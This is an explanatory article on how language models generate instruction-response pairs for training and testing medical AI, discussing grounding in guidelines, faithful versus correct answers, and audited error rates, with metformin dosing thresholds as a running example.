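# Training and test data written by language models in medicine and other high-stakes fields

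## What are model-written training and test pairs?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. Developers use large collections of examples to teach these models new tasks and to test how well they perform them. Each example, called an instruction-response pair, contains an instruction or question and the response a model should give. People once wrote nearly all of these pairs, but now they are often written by a language model, called the generator or, in some papers, the teacher model. Developers also use generated pairs in medicine, law and finance, where a wrong answer can injure someone or cost them money.

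A medical pair can be very short. *MedAlpaca* (Han, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to turn medical students' own revision flashcards into questions and answers. One question reads "What are the cautionary considerations and contraindications for the use of β-blockers?" (Beta-blockers are drugs that slow the heart.) The answer is that doctors must use them cautiously in decompensated heart failure, meaning heart failure that has suddenly got worse, and must not use them in cardiogenic shock, when the heart no longer pumps enough blood to supply the organs. The flashcard is the source passage, meaning the text from which the generator writes a pair. A source passage can also come from a guideline, textbook, paper or record.

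Some datasets split the question into an instruction and a separate input. In an example from Nazar's (2025) tutorial for clinicians, *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, the instruction is to classify some drugs, and the input lists carvedilol and rivaroxaban. The split is mostly a matter of file format, and "pair" covers both layouts.

Developers use pairs in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, in which they take a model that has already learned general language from an enormous body of text and train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The training program feeds in a question and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the stored answer more probable. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns only from the words of the answer, and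 the question serves as context. For a question x and an answer of n words y₁ … yₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all n words, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the next word. The sum has no term for whether the answer is true, so training raises the probability of a false answer in the same way as a true one.

The second use is testing. A test set is a collection of pairs that developers keep out of training. The model answers the questions, and a person or program compares its answers with the stored ones. A simple program can do this for multiple-choice questions, but for free text developers often use a judge model, a language model that scores other models' answers. The comparison means little if the training data contains the test items or close paraphrases of them, a problem called contamination.

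### From Self-Instruct to medical corpora

The models used in work from before 2025 are now obsolete, but that work set the pattern. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) began with 175 tasks that the team and their labmates had written by hand. At each step, they prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to write new tasks after showing it eight from the pool, six written by people and two that it had generated earlier. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new task. A filter discarded any instruction worded too similarly to an existing one. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the data it had generated. On tasks the model had not seen, its score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human-written data, scored 40.8.

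One of the researchers also checked 200 of the examples and judged only 58% of the outputs correct. The team argued that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly right, and so could help a model learn to follow instructions. That argument seems fair for teaching a model how to respond to a request, but it is much weaker for teaching it the dose of a drug.

Medical versions followed within months. Their makers disagreed about whether to generate the medical data, and both sides had reasonable concerns that still apply. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDoctor*, used 52,000 generated examples from Stanford University's Alpaca project to give their model basic conversational skill, and about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors from a consultation website to teach it medicine. They had considered generating the dialogues but expected over-specific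 descriptions with little variety. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HuaTuo*, thought conversations were more likely to contain human errors, so they sampled entries from a Chinese medical knowledge graph (a database of diseases, drugs, symptoms and the links between them) and used OpenAI's models to write over 8,000 pairs from those entries.

MedAlpaca's collection of more than 160,000 entries included the flashcards, forum answers with at least five up-votes, and paragraphs from WikiDoc, a collaborative medical site. For much of the WikiDoc material, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote only the question, by rephrasing the heading, and the paragraph became the answer. So in a pair described as "model-written", a model may have written only the question or only the answer. AlpaCare, another early medical model, followed the Self-Instruct pattern more closely. According to Nazar, its developers used GPT-4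 to expand 167 expert-curated examples into more than 52,000.

The practice has since become common. In *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 59 peer-reviewed biomedical studies from January 2020 to April 2025 that met their criteria, with steep growth after 2022. Most of the datasets had fewer than 10,000 samples. Some newer ones are far larger, and generated text can make up most of a medical model's fine-tuning data. It accounts for roughly 64% of the corpus that Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fully Open Meditron*. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes a model that assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes to clinical notes and was trained and evaluated entirely on generated data.

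### Why developers generate pairs

The most obvious reason to use model-written pairs is to save expert time. Physicians who write or label thousands of examples have less time for patients, and *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) lists slow and expensive expert annotation among the main barriers in the field. With a language model, the developer can choose the label first, such as "urgent", and have the model write a patient's message to match, so the message already has a label. Apartsin and Aperstein call such labels provisional. An expert still has to check whether the message really describes an urgent case, which usually takes less time than writing it.

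Privacy laws such as the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restrict the use of patient records. Removing identities from the records is costly and imperfect, and language models can memorize parts of their training text. To protect privacy, the developers of the medical coding project worked inside a secure environment to reduce real clinical documents to abstract descriptions of structure and style, without patient details. They then picked a diagnosis code at random, added codes that plausibly occur alongside it, and had a model write a note to fit the codes and the description. Ruhland, Bahcivan and colleagues (2026) avoided patient records altogether in *MedChat* by fine-tuning a history-taking chatbot on model-written dialogues that drew on public datasets of symptoms and diseases.

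Whether generated data protects privacy depends partly on where the generator runs. About two thirds of the studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed used closed models through a company's online interface. If the source passage is a patient's record, that means sending the record to the company. Partly for this reason, *SAGE* (2026) uses small models that run locally and draw on public medical taxonomies.

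The third reason is that real data contains few cases of rare diseases and dangerous emergencies. In the public medical question sets that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues pooled, emergency care accounted for 15% of the material and life-threatening cases for under 9%. A developer can have a language model write as many of these cases as the training set needs. There is some evidence that this works. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), a model trained only on synthetic cases performed about as well as one trained only on real case reports. The synthetic cases came from structured knowledge bases, though, and somebody had to know the disease well enough to fill those in. When little has been recorded about a condition, generating more text about it doesn't add medical knowledge.

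### The stages of production

Projects differ in detail, but the work generally runs in this order.

1. **Choose sources.** Developers select guidelines, textbooks, papers, records or databases. Tying each pair to a source, so that a reader can trace and check its content there, is grounding. The selection also limits coverage, the share of the source material, or of the questions users really ask, that the pairs represent.
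2. **Generate.** Developers prompt the generator with a source passage, instructions and often a few sample pairs.
3. **Filter.** A checker, which may be a simple program or another model, accepts or rejects each pair. The checker in Wang and colleagues' Self-Instruct removed instructions of unsuitable length, outputs that merely repeated the input, and identical inputs with conflicting outputs. Rules like these catch malformed pairs and let well-formed falsehoods through. A checker can do more where a gold label exists, that is, an answer already known and trusted, such as the official key to an exam question.
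4. **Review.** Experts read the pairs, or more often a sample of them. The developers of *SAGE* acknowledge that the scale of their data ruled out a full check by clinicians, and that subtle clinical errors may remain.
5. **Train or test.** The surviving pairs go into fine-tuning or into a test set.

Developers can use the new model's output as training data for the next model. If they do this repeatedly, they risk model collapse, in which successive models lose rare content and become less accurate.

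An error in a pair has different effects in training and in a test. In training, a wrong pair is one example among thousands, and correct pairs on the same subject may outweigh it, though they may not if the generator makes the same mistake every time. In a test, a wrong pair is a wrong answer key, so a model loses the mark if it answers correctly and gains it if it shares the generator's mistake. Tests are also much smaller than training sets. One of the exam sets on which Han and colleagues tested their models had 120 questions. In a set of that size, a single wrong key would change a score by 0.8 percentage points. If six keys were wrong, a model with perfect medical knowledge would score 95% and could score lower than a worse model that had learned from the same generator.

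### Faithful and correct

An answer is faithful if the source passage supports everything in it. It is correct if it is true and appropriate by current expert knowledge, whatever the source passage contains. The distinction comes from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles they summarized. One model's summary of an article about the London mayoral race correctly put the election in 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. The year is an unsupported addition, meaning a statement in a response that the source does not contain. Such additions can be true or false, but over 90% of the material that the 2020 models brought in from outside the articles was wrong.

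The opposite case, an answer that is faithful to its source but wrong, is more awkward in medicine. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that children at high risk of allergy not eat peanut until age three. The advice rested on expert opinion, not trials, and according to the review *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy*, it probably contributed to the rise in peanut allergy. The Academy partly reversed it in 2008. A trial then randomized 640 high-risk infants to eat peanut or avoid it until age five. Among those with no skin reaction to peanut at the start, 13.7% of the avoiders were allergic at five, compared with 1.9% of the eaters. US guidelines changed as a result. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) recommends peanut-containing food from as early as four to six months for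 infants with severe eczema or egg allergy, and advises strongly considering allergy testing first.

If a generator receives one of these two documents and writes a pair about when a baby with severe eczema should first eat peanut, four outcomes are possible.

| Source passage | Generated answer | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 guidelines | As early as 4 to 6 months, with testing considered first | Yes | Yes |
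| 2000 advice | Not before age three | Yes | No |
| 2000 advice | As early as 4 to 6 months, with testing considered first | No | Yes |
| 2017 guidelines | Not before age three | No | No |

The second row accurately summarizes withdrawn advice. A checker that compares the answer with the source will correctly pass it, because they agree. The same checker will reject the third row, which is the answer a parent needs. Faithfulness is easier to check than correctness, because anyone who can read both texts can judge it, and so can a program to some extent. A reviewer needs to know current medical advice to judge correctness.

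Guidelines still change in this way. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recent case from cancer care, in which the European urology guideline dropped its recommendations for the drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2025 after its US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. A source can also be wrong from the start, and a pair that faithfully repeats its error will be false. The sample drug entry that Wang and colleagues print in *HuaTuo* is for metformin, a diabetes drug, but it also classes metformin as an anti-tuberculosis drug and lists isoniazid, which treats tuberculosis, among the ingredients.

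The generator's own knowledge also leans towards the past, so it does not correct for old sources. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models answered less accurately the more recent the guideline, and that their training cutoff dates did not fully explain the decline. A plausible explanation is that older guidelines appear more often in training data because other texts have had more years to cite them.

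## How is a pair tied to a source document?

The record that ties a pair to its source can be a link to a research paper, the exact sentence that supports the answer, or just a letter from an exam key. Making one pair by hand is the easiest way to see how useful these records are.

### A worked example

Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. The kidneys clear it from the body, and if they work poorly, the drug can build up and cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. Most reported cases occurred in patients with significant kidney impairment, according to the US label's warnings, which the drug database NDCList reproduces. The label therefore has a passage on kidney function, which uses the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Healthy young adults usually have a value above 90.

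The passage, as reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Metformin Hydrochloride Prescribing Information*, comes down to five instructions:

- Measure eGFR before starting metformin.
- Metformin is contraindicated (doctors must not give it) if eGFR is below 30.
- Starting metformin is not recommended if eGFR is between 30 and 45.
- Measure eGFR at least once a year, and more often in patients at risk of kidney problems, such as the elderly.
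- If a patient already takes metformin and eGFR falls below 45, assess the benefits and risks of continuing.

To make a pair, a developer extracts this passage, picks one instruction, writes a question that the instruction answers, writes the answer, and attaches the supporting words.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | US label for metformin tablets, passage on kidney function |
| Question | An adult with type 2 diabetes has an eGFR of 38 and has never taken metformin. Should the doctor start it? |
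| Answer | Starting metformin is not recommended, because the eGFR is between 30 and 45. |
| Supporting words | "not recommended in patients with eGFR between 30 to 45" |

A reviewer can check this pair in under a minute by finding the words in the label, confirming that 38 is in the range, and making sure the answer claims nothing more. Without "has never taken metformin", the question would have two answers, because the last instruction applies to patients who already take the drug. An answer of "No, never" would have turned advice into a ban. A generator makes choices like these for every pair it writes, and nobody reviews most of them.

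### Pairs written from papers and guidelines

The most direct method automates these steps. Zheng, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *MIRIAD*, took 894,352 medical papers from an open research collection and cut them into passages of up to 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. They gave each passage to GPT-3.5-Turbo and asked for questions that the passage alone could answer. Each question also had to make sense to someone who had never seen the passage. Many did not, and a filter removed nearly 5 million of the more than 10 million pairs for phrases such as "according to the passage". That left 5,821,948 pairs, about seven per paper, each linked to its passage and paper.

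With the link, a reader who doubts an answer knows which passage to check. The passage may run to several paragraphs, and the answer may not be there. Even an answer that matches the passage can mislead, because the passage may describe a hypothesis, a result in mice, or an older finding that the paper later rejects. Peer reviewers judged the paper as a whole, and nobody checked whether each 750-word passage could be relied on without the rest of the paper.

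Guidelines are a better source for advice, because a committee has weighed many papers and decided what doctors should do. For the guideline part of Fully Open Meditron, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, one whole guideline at a time and asked for exactly ten multiple-choice questions about invented patients. The prompt required questions based strictly on the guideline. The wrong options had to be common mistakes that were incorrect under that guideline, though another country's guideline might accept one of them.

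The prompt also asked for each patient's age, symptoms, examination findings and travel history. A guideline rarely contains such details about an individual, so the generator has to make them up, and a made-up detail can change the right answer. The explanation had to justify the answer "without mentioning the guideline". This requirement, like the filter in *MIRIAD*, makes the text read naturally, but a model trained on the text learns a recommendation without learning who made it, and only the developers' records link the text to its source.

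It is somewhat unclear from those records how many guidelines the pairs represent. The paper describes the pairs as grounded in 46,469 guidelines from 16 institutions, but it counts 16,300 guidelines when comparing them with the generated questions. At ten questions each, 46,469 guidelines would have yielded over 460,000 pairs, and 16,300 would have yielded 163,000. The corpus has 145,681 pairs, which fits the smaller count much better.

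The guideline pairs are one of three generated parts of the corpus, which also includes questions from eight existing public datasets.

| Part of the corpus | Items | What the generator received |
|---|---|---|
| Public question sets | 216,719 | Not applicable: existing questions |
| Exam-style questions | 214,654 | Five sample questions with answers |
| Guideline questions | 145,681 | One whole guideline |
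| Clinical vignettes | 24,465 | Five sample vignettes |

For the exam-style part, the generator received five questions from the public sets and had to match their format and difficulty without copying them. For the vignettes, which are short patient stories ending in an open question, it received five written by experts and produced a new one, and a later step supplied the answer. In both parts, the medical content of a new question came from what the generator had learned in training, so about 62% of the generated items have no source document that a reviewer could open. The guideline items are also short and make up only about 12% of the generated text. The paper's name for the exam-style part, "Synthetic Curated QA", is easy to misread because people curated the sample questions, not the generated ones.

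### Exam answers expanded into reasoning

Medical exams come with official answers, so they are a plentiful source of gold labels, but a model doesn't learn much from an answer letter alone. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to turn short answers into reasoned ones. Most of their 419,938 generated samples came from exams and other question sets with known answers. For questions from US medical board exams, they put the correct answer and an explanation from an earlier dataset into the prompt, and Llama had to summarize the question, discuss each option and reason to the final choice.

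About half of the samples came from PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about the abstracts of research papers. The prompt for these samples included the abstract and an answer taken from its conclusion, so these pairs have a source passage. A set of Spanish specialist exams and a collection of general exam questions had no explanations, so the team gave the model the correct answer and had it try again whenever its conclusion didn't match.

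This method ties the final choice to the official key, but it does much less to ensure that the reasoning is sound, and the reasoning is most of the text that the trained model will learn from. If the prompt already contains the answer B, the generator will write an argument for B, sound or not. For example, an exam question might ask which drug to stop when a patient's eGFR has fallen to 25, with metformin as the official answer. An explanation might correctly conclude that the doctor should stop metformin, but give the false reason that metformin damages the kidneys. The actual danger is that failing kidneys can't clear the drug. A program that compares only the final letters would accept the explanation.

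An explanation written by a person lowers this risk, because the generator can expand it instead of writing its own. It doesn't help if the answer key is wrong or outdated. The Spanish exams are from 2013 to 2017, and an exam board has little reason to correct an old key when a guideline changes. The generator would then argue persuasively for withdrawn advice.

### Patient notes and questions they cannot answer

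A question about a patient's record can be answered only if the record contains the fact. If a hospital note lists metformin twice a day but gives no eGFR, the right response to "What was the patient's eGFR?" is that the note doesn't contain it, though models are prone to supply a number anyway.

Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, wrote training pairs to discourage this. They wanted small models that a hospital could run on its own computers to find facts in notes, such as which patients might qualify for a clinical trial. Their source passages were 10,000 discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when patients leave hospital, from a research database of records without names. For each summary, they asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for 20 yes-or-no questions, 20 questions with numerical answers,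 and 20 that seemed relevant to the patient but could not be answered from the note.

Each pair has seven fields:

1. the question
2. its type
3. the answer
4. the section of the note that contains the answer
5. the exact words that support it
6. a difficulty rating from 1 to 10
7. an explanation

For an unanswerable question, the section is "Not Found" and the supporting words are "Not in Note". These questions make up a third of the roughly 634,000 pairs. They seem to matter a great deal, since a model the team trained without them failed every yes-or-no test question that the note could not answer.

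The quotation saves a reviewer much of the work of checking, because the reviewer or a program can search the note for the quoted words. Kotschenreuther (2024), in *EHR-DS-QA*, had earlier published 156,599 pairs from 21,466 discharge summaries. He left out quotations because he judged that the exact location of an answer mattered less with newer models. To check one of those answers, a reviewer has to read through the note, and the notes average 1,250 words.

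An answer can be wrong even when the text quoted to support it appears in the source document. When Woo and colleagues read a sample, they found that the generator had correctly identified a woman's hemoglobin value but labeled it too low based on the range for men. It had also reduced ranges such as 60–70% to a single endpoint. In one case, it answered a question with digits that were in the note but came from a redaction tag, the marker that replaces identifying details.

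A quotation also cannot show what an answer leaves out. Most of the errors that a physician found in Kotschenreuther's pairs were omissions from lists, such as a missing discharge medicine. Every medicine still on such a list could have had a perfect quotation.

It can be hard to tell whether a question is unanswerable when the note doesn't mention the condition it asks about. If a note never mentions a stroke, the patient may not have had one, or nobody may have recorded it. The generator sometimes answered "no" to such questions and sometimes marked them unanswerable. Woo and colleagues suggest asking whether the note records a history of stroke, because that question has a definite answer. A clinician can then decide what the absence means.

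The generator also often repeated the same unanswerable questions. In a test set of 42,498 pairs, 666 had questions about a six-minute walking test, and none of the answers were in the notes. A model trained on pairs like these might learn to respond "not in the note" whenever a question mentions a walking test, regardless of what is in the note.

### Guidelines turned into code

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, took the answer out of the generator's hands. They turned each recommendation into a small computer program and let the program work out the answer. For the metformin passage, the program might look like this:

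```python
def metformin_advice(egfr, already_taking):
    if egfr < 30:
        return "contraindicated"
    if egfr < 45 and already_taking:
        return "assess benefits and risks of continuing"
    if egfr < 45:
        return "starting not recommended"
    return "no kidney restriction in this passage"
```

The program is a function, Y = f(X), where X is a list of facts about the patient and Y is the advice. For a patient with an eGFR of 38 and no earlier use of metformin, it returns "starting not recommended". A language model then writes out the reasoning that leads from the facts to the advice.

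The team produced their questions in five steps:

1. They began with 37,970 guideline documents and kept those from two US sources, because recommendations differ between countries. After they removed duplicates and incomplete documents, 841 guidelines remained.
2. A language model found 4,750 possible recommendations. For each, it noted the patients concerned, their condition, the action to take, any exceptions and, where available, the grade of the evidence. The team kept 3,796.
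3. They converted each recommendation into a decision tree, a series of conditions that branches until it reaches a piece of advice. A language model checked the trees and passed 2,800.
4. They turned the trees into programs, of which 2,793 ran properly and matched their trees.
5. They fed the programs invented patients, chosen so that the questions covered every condition in a tree and so that "no diagnosis" did not become the usual answer.

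This gave 4,963 factual questions about what the guideline advises for a given patient. The team also made 5,028 counterfactual questions about how the advice would change if one fact were different. These leave out another fact, which the model has to infer. For example, a question might state that a patient has never taken metformin and that the program's advice is "starting not recommended", but leave out the eGFR. The model then has to work out what the advice would be if the same patient were already taking the drug.

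To answer, a model must first work out from the original advice that the eGFR is at least 30 and below 45. It then changes the one fact, keeps the eGFR the same, and applies the rule again, which gives "assess benefits and risks of continuing". If a is the set of facts that stay the same, h is the hidden fact and x is the fact that changes to x′, the original advice is f(a, h, x) and the new advice is f(a, h, x′). The developers ran the program twice to get both, and kept only questions in which the advice changed. A model that has only memorized "kidney disease, avoid metformin" will get these questions wrong.

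Because a computer does the comparing, ranges can't cause the errors they caused for the generator in Woo and colleagues' study. But the program may still not match the guideline. Language models extracted the recommendations and checked the trees, and if they misread a threshold, every question computed from that program will be wrong in the same way. Writing the code also requires decisions that the text leaves open. The label's "between 30 to 45" doesn't specify what to do at exactly 45, and the program above treats 45 as outside the range.

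Some advice can't be written as code. To "assess the benefits and risks", a doctor has to think about a particular patient, and a program can only repeat the words. Shen and colleagues discarded 827 possible recommendations that lacked a concrete condition and action, so advice that leaves more to judgment is probably scarce in their data. The method also produces far less data, about 10,000 questions compared with the 5.8 million pairs in *MIRIAD*.

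### What is lost when a passage is cut out

A passage can be accurate and still mislead, because the rest of the document may limit it. For example, a patient with an eGFR of 55 is above every threshold in the metformin passage. But MDedge's *Revised Labeling for Metformin-Containing Drugs* reports that patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60 should stop metformin for a scan with iodinated contrast, a dye that makes blood vessels visible, and have their kidney function checked again 48 hours later. Another section of the label, also on NDCList, advises against metformin for patients with liver impairment. A generator that has only the kidney passage could write a pair that omits these exceptions and is unsafe for both groups of patients.

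The passage refers to other sections, but a generator can't follow those references if the prompt doesn't include the sections. Even the official summary at the top of a label is not enough. Salix's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for a brand of metformin opens by warning that the highlights "do not include all the information needed" for safe use.

A cut can also separate advice from the people it was meant for. The metformin label once had different limits for men and women, so an excerpt that included only one limit would have been wrong for patients of the other sex. Appropriate treatment also depends on location. The physicians who reviewed Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' prompts changed the instructions on "outdated" treatments because some of these treatments are still standard care in places with few resources.

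A source document's date is easy to lose, because it is usually on the title page. The older metformin label, which appears in *Should Metformin Use In Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease Be Expanded?*, ruled out the drug if creatinine, a waste product in the blood, was above 1.5 mg/dL in men or 1.4 in women. In April 2016 the US drug regulator, the FDA, required the eGFR thresholds instead, because eGFR also accounts for factors such as age and sex. diaTribe's *Metformin is Safe for Over 1 Million More People* estimated that up to 1.6 million people might gain access to the drug. A pair written from the older label would be faithful to it but would wrongly deny some of these people metformin, and its wording would not show its age. Almost all the source text in *MIRIAD* dates from 1970 to 2021. The links let a developer look up each paper's year, but a model trained only on the questions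 and answers is not given the year.

Finally, a pair can lose the strength of a recommendation. The metformin passage prohibits use below 30, advises against starting between 30 and 45, and calls for judgment when a current user falls below 45. Because a multiple-choice question needs one right option, a generator may turn all three into "avoid metformin". Guidelines often also grade the evidence behind their advice. A pair that gave the 2000 peanut advice without mentioning that it rested on expert opinion would have left out the best reason to doubt it.

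Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues put the whole guideline in the prompt. This avoids cutting it, but the generator can still miss an exception that appears forty pages later. Shen and colleagues list patients, exceptions and evidence grades, which helps only if those details appear in the question or the answer.

### Why a generator may answer from memory

A generator's answer depends on both the passage in its prompt and what it learned in training. The model chooses each word using the probabilities p(yₜ | s, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where s is the source passage, q is the rest of the prompt and the y terms are the words of the answer. These probabilities also depend on the model's internal numbers, which training adjusted using a great many texts about metformin. The calculation doesn't record whether a word came from the passage or from training. An instruction to use only the passage is part of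 the prompt, so it increases the passage's influence but can't stop the model from using what it learned in training.

If the passage and the generator's memory agree, there is no harm, though a developer can't tell which one the generator used. If the passage lacks something that other texts on the subject usually include, the generator might add it from memory. For a patient who takes metformin and has an eGFR of 38, it might add that the doctor should halve the dose. The label's kidney passage doesn't include this advice, so the addition is unsupported, but it is hard to notice because a physician reviewing the pair might well agree with it. The passage and the memory can also conflict, as when a generator trained on years of texts with the old creatinine limits uses them in an answer about the new label.

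A prompt that asks for more than the source contains can make the generator more likely to add outside material. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' prompt asked for ten questions from every guideline, however short. If a guideline has only three recommendations, the generator must either repeat itself or use material from elsewhere.

One way to detect the problem is to alter the passage. If a developer changes the label's 30 to 35 in the prompt, a generator that relies on the passage will write 35, and one that relies on memory will write 30. (The developer must then delete the altered pairs, since they are false.)

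Asking the generator for a quotation helps less if it writes the quotation after the answer. Woo and colleagues' list of fields puts the answer before the supporting words. If the generator follows that order, it looks for a sentence to support an answer it has already given. If it wrote the quotation first, the answer could depend on the quotation.

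## How often are the pairs wrong, and in what ways?

Published error rates for automatically written medical answers range from less than 1% to more than 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in what reviewers counted as an error.

### Five kinds of error

In the metformin example, the patient has an eGFR of 38 and has never taken the drug. The label's passage on kidney function supports one answer, that starting metformin is not recommended. A generator could get this wrong in at least five ways.

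| Error | Faulty answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Starting metformin is not recommended. The doctor should prescribe linagliptin instead. | The passage names no other drug. |
| Contradiction | Yes. Metformin is safe to start at any eGFR above 30. | The passage advises against starting between 30 and 45. |
| Omitted exception | No. Metformin is not recommended for patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45. | Patients who already take it may be able to continue. |
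| Outdated source | Yes, if creatinine is below 1.5 mg/dL in a man or 1.4 in a woman. | The label dropped this rule in 2016. |
| Question the passage does not answer | (To the question "What should the starting dose be?") 500 mg once a day. | The passage gives no doses. |

A reviewer can find the addition and the contradiction by checking each statement in the answer against the passage, and the omission by checking the passage for anything the answer leaves out. Neither check reveals the outdated answer, because it matches its source. For this reason, two oncologists in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) scored 80 answers twice, once for whether the answer was clinically correct and once for whether they could find it in the guideline. Few other audits score these separately.

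Contradictions can be very small. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert review of 100 claims from generated answers found five errors, none of them inventions, although an automatic checker had accepted all 100 claims. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and another turned a Class IIa recommendation into the stronger Class I. The metformin answer would contain a similar error if it said "because the eGFR is between 30 and 40". The advice would still be right for a patient with an eGFR of 38, but a model that learned this rule would give the wrong advice for a patient with an eGFR of 42.

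An answer can also attach a true fact to the wrong person. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) reports eight test questions whose reference answers attributed a disease to the patient when the hospital record listed it under family history.

One answer can contain several of these errors, so studies need a rule for counting them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) instructs its judge model to mark a sentence as contradicted if the quoted guideline text contradicts any point in it, even if the quotation supports the other points. A study with a less strict rule would report fewer contradictions from the same text.

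### Lists and multiple-choice questions

In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026), researchers at the US National Library of Medicine had Meta's LLaMA-70B-Instruct write 5,543 pairs, each from a different textbook paragraph. Medically trained annotators checked each pair against its paragraph. They rated its relevance to general practice from 1 to 5, and could dispute it for factual errors or leave feedback. A second annotator independently checked about 45% of the pairs.

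The team classed 1,090 answers, or 19.7%, as hallucinations, a common term for content that a model makes up. Yet 98.8% of the pairs received the top relevance rating. The two figures are compatible because a pair about a common drug can be highly relevant and still wrong. The paper treats the relevance rating as a measure of plausibility and concludes that a non-expert would have trouble spotting the errors. That is probably true, but the annotators did not rate how convincing the answers were.

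The 19.7% is best understood as the share of answers that annotators objected to. The paper defines hallucinations broadly, counting irrelevant statements and answers that don't follow the instructions as well as false statements. The count is based on the annotators' 461 disputes and 641 items of feedback. (These add up to 1,102, slightly more than the 1,090 pairs counted, perhaps because some pairs received both.) The paper describes the feedback flag in one place as a mark for "more obvious hallucinations" and in another as "comment-only feedback". If only the disputes were factual errors, the rate would be 8.3%. However, the count leaves out any errors that the annotators missed.

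The paper's counts also differ widely between question formats. Questions in the inverse formats are about what is not the case, such as which drug is not safe.

| Format | Pairs | Flags per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| List | 855 | 43 |
| Multiple choice | 904 | 32 |
| Short answer | 448 | 13 |
| Short answer, inverse | 813 | 13 |
| True or false | 897 | 12 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 814 | 11 |
| Multi-step reasoning, inverse | 812 | 10 |

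Lists and multiple-choice questions made up about a third of the pairs but accounted for 60% of the flags. A list is wrong if it has one item too many or too few. When the team later asked eight models to list all the contraindications to metformin, six left out real ones or added unsupported ones. For a multiple-choice question, the generator also has to write options that are all definitely wrong. The team's software added more tempting wrong options to both formats after generation, which may have created some of the errors.

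In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), medical experts reviewed draft questions about which part of a patient's discharge summaries supports an answer. They revised 5.3% of the options marked as correct. They also revised 5.2% of the options marked as incorrect, because those options were in fact correct. Each question had four options marked as incorrect, so the experts made 1,676 revisions of this second kind in 8,036 questions, or about one for every five questions.

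### Additions to short sources

If the source is only a few words long, the generator has to add information to write a full answer. In *StethoLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models such as GPT-4o to write 77,027 pairs about recordings of hearts, lungs and coughs. The models wrote the questions and answers from labels that came with the recordings, such as "crackles" and "pneumonia", rather than from the recordings themselves. One of the researchers, who had clinical training, then checked ten pairs for each of seven tasks.

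Of the 70 pairs, 56 were accurate. Eleven added a medical interpretation that was not in the labels, two added sounds, and one contradicted its label. Differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the findings, had the fewest accurate pairs, with six out of ten. Explaining a diagnosis had seven, and classifying a recording as normal or abnormal had eight. With ten pairs per task, gaps this small could be chance, but the order is plausible because a yes-or-no label is enough to classify a recording but not to explain a diagnosis.

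The paper considers over-elaboration less of a problem than added sounds because the interpretations were medically reasonable. But the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. For a recording labeled "crackles", one answer mentioned "coarse crackles" and attributed them to fluid and collapsed air sacs. The reviewer classed this as over-elaboration, but "coarse" describes the sound, and the paper lists coarse versus fine crackles among the features that matter for diagnosis. A model trained on this pair would learn to call the crackles coarse, although the label doesn't support that.

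The one contradiction is also debatable. The label recorded no murmur and an abnormal outcome, and the answer suggested a possible valve problem. Faulty heart valves often, but not always, cause murmurs.

In an earlier paper, *Language Models as Semantic Teachers*, an overlapping team (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a narrower job. They asked it for short clinical reports on recordings from several of the same collections and told it to use only the information provided. A lung specialist checked 50 of the reports. None contradicted the labels and all were clinically plausible, but six contained unsupported detail. One, for example, mentioned "no abnormalities in respiratory function", which a doctor can't conclude from normal breath sounds in one place.

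The paper gives these reports an accuracy of 100% because it defines accuracy as agreement with the labels and counts unsupported detail separately. The StethoLM reviewer counted a pair as accurate only if it added no unsupported detail. When either definition is applied to both audits, most of the difference disappears.

| Material | Nothing contradicts the labels | Nothing contradicts or goes beyond the labels |
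|---|---|---|
| 70 question-and-answer pairs | 69 (99%) | 56 (80%) |
| 50 clinical reports | 50 (100%) | 44 (88%) |

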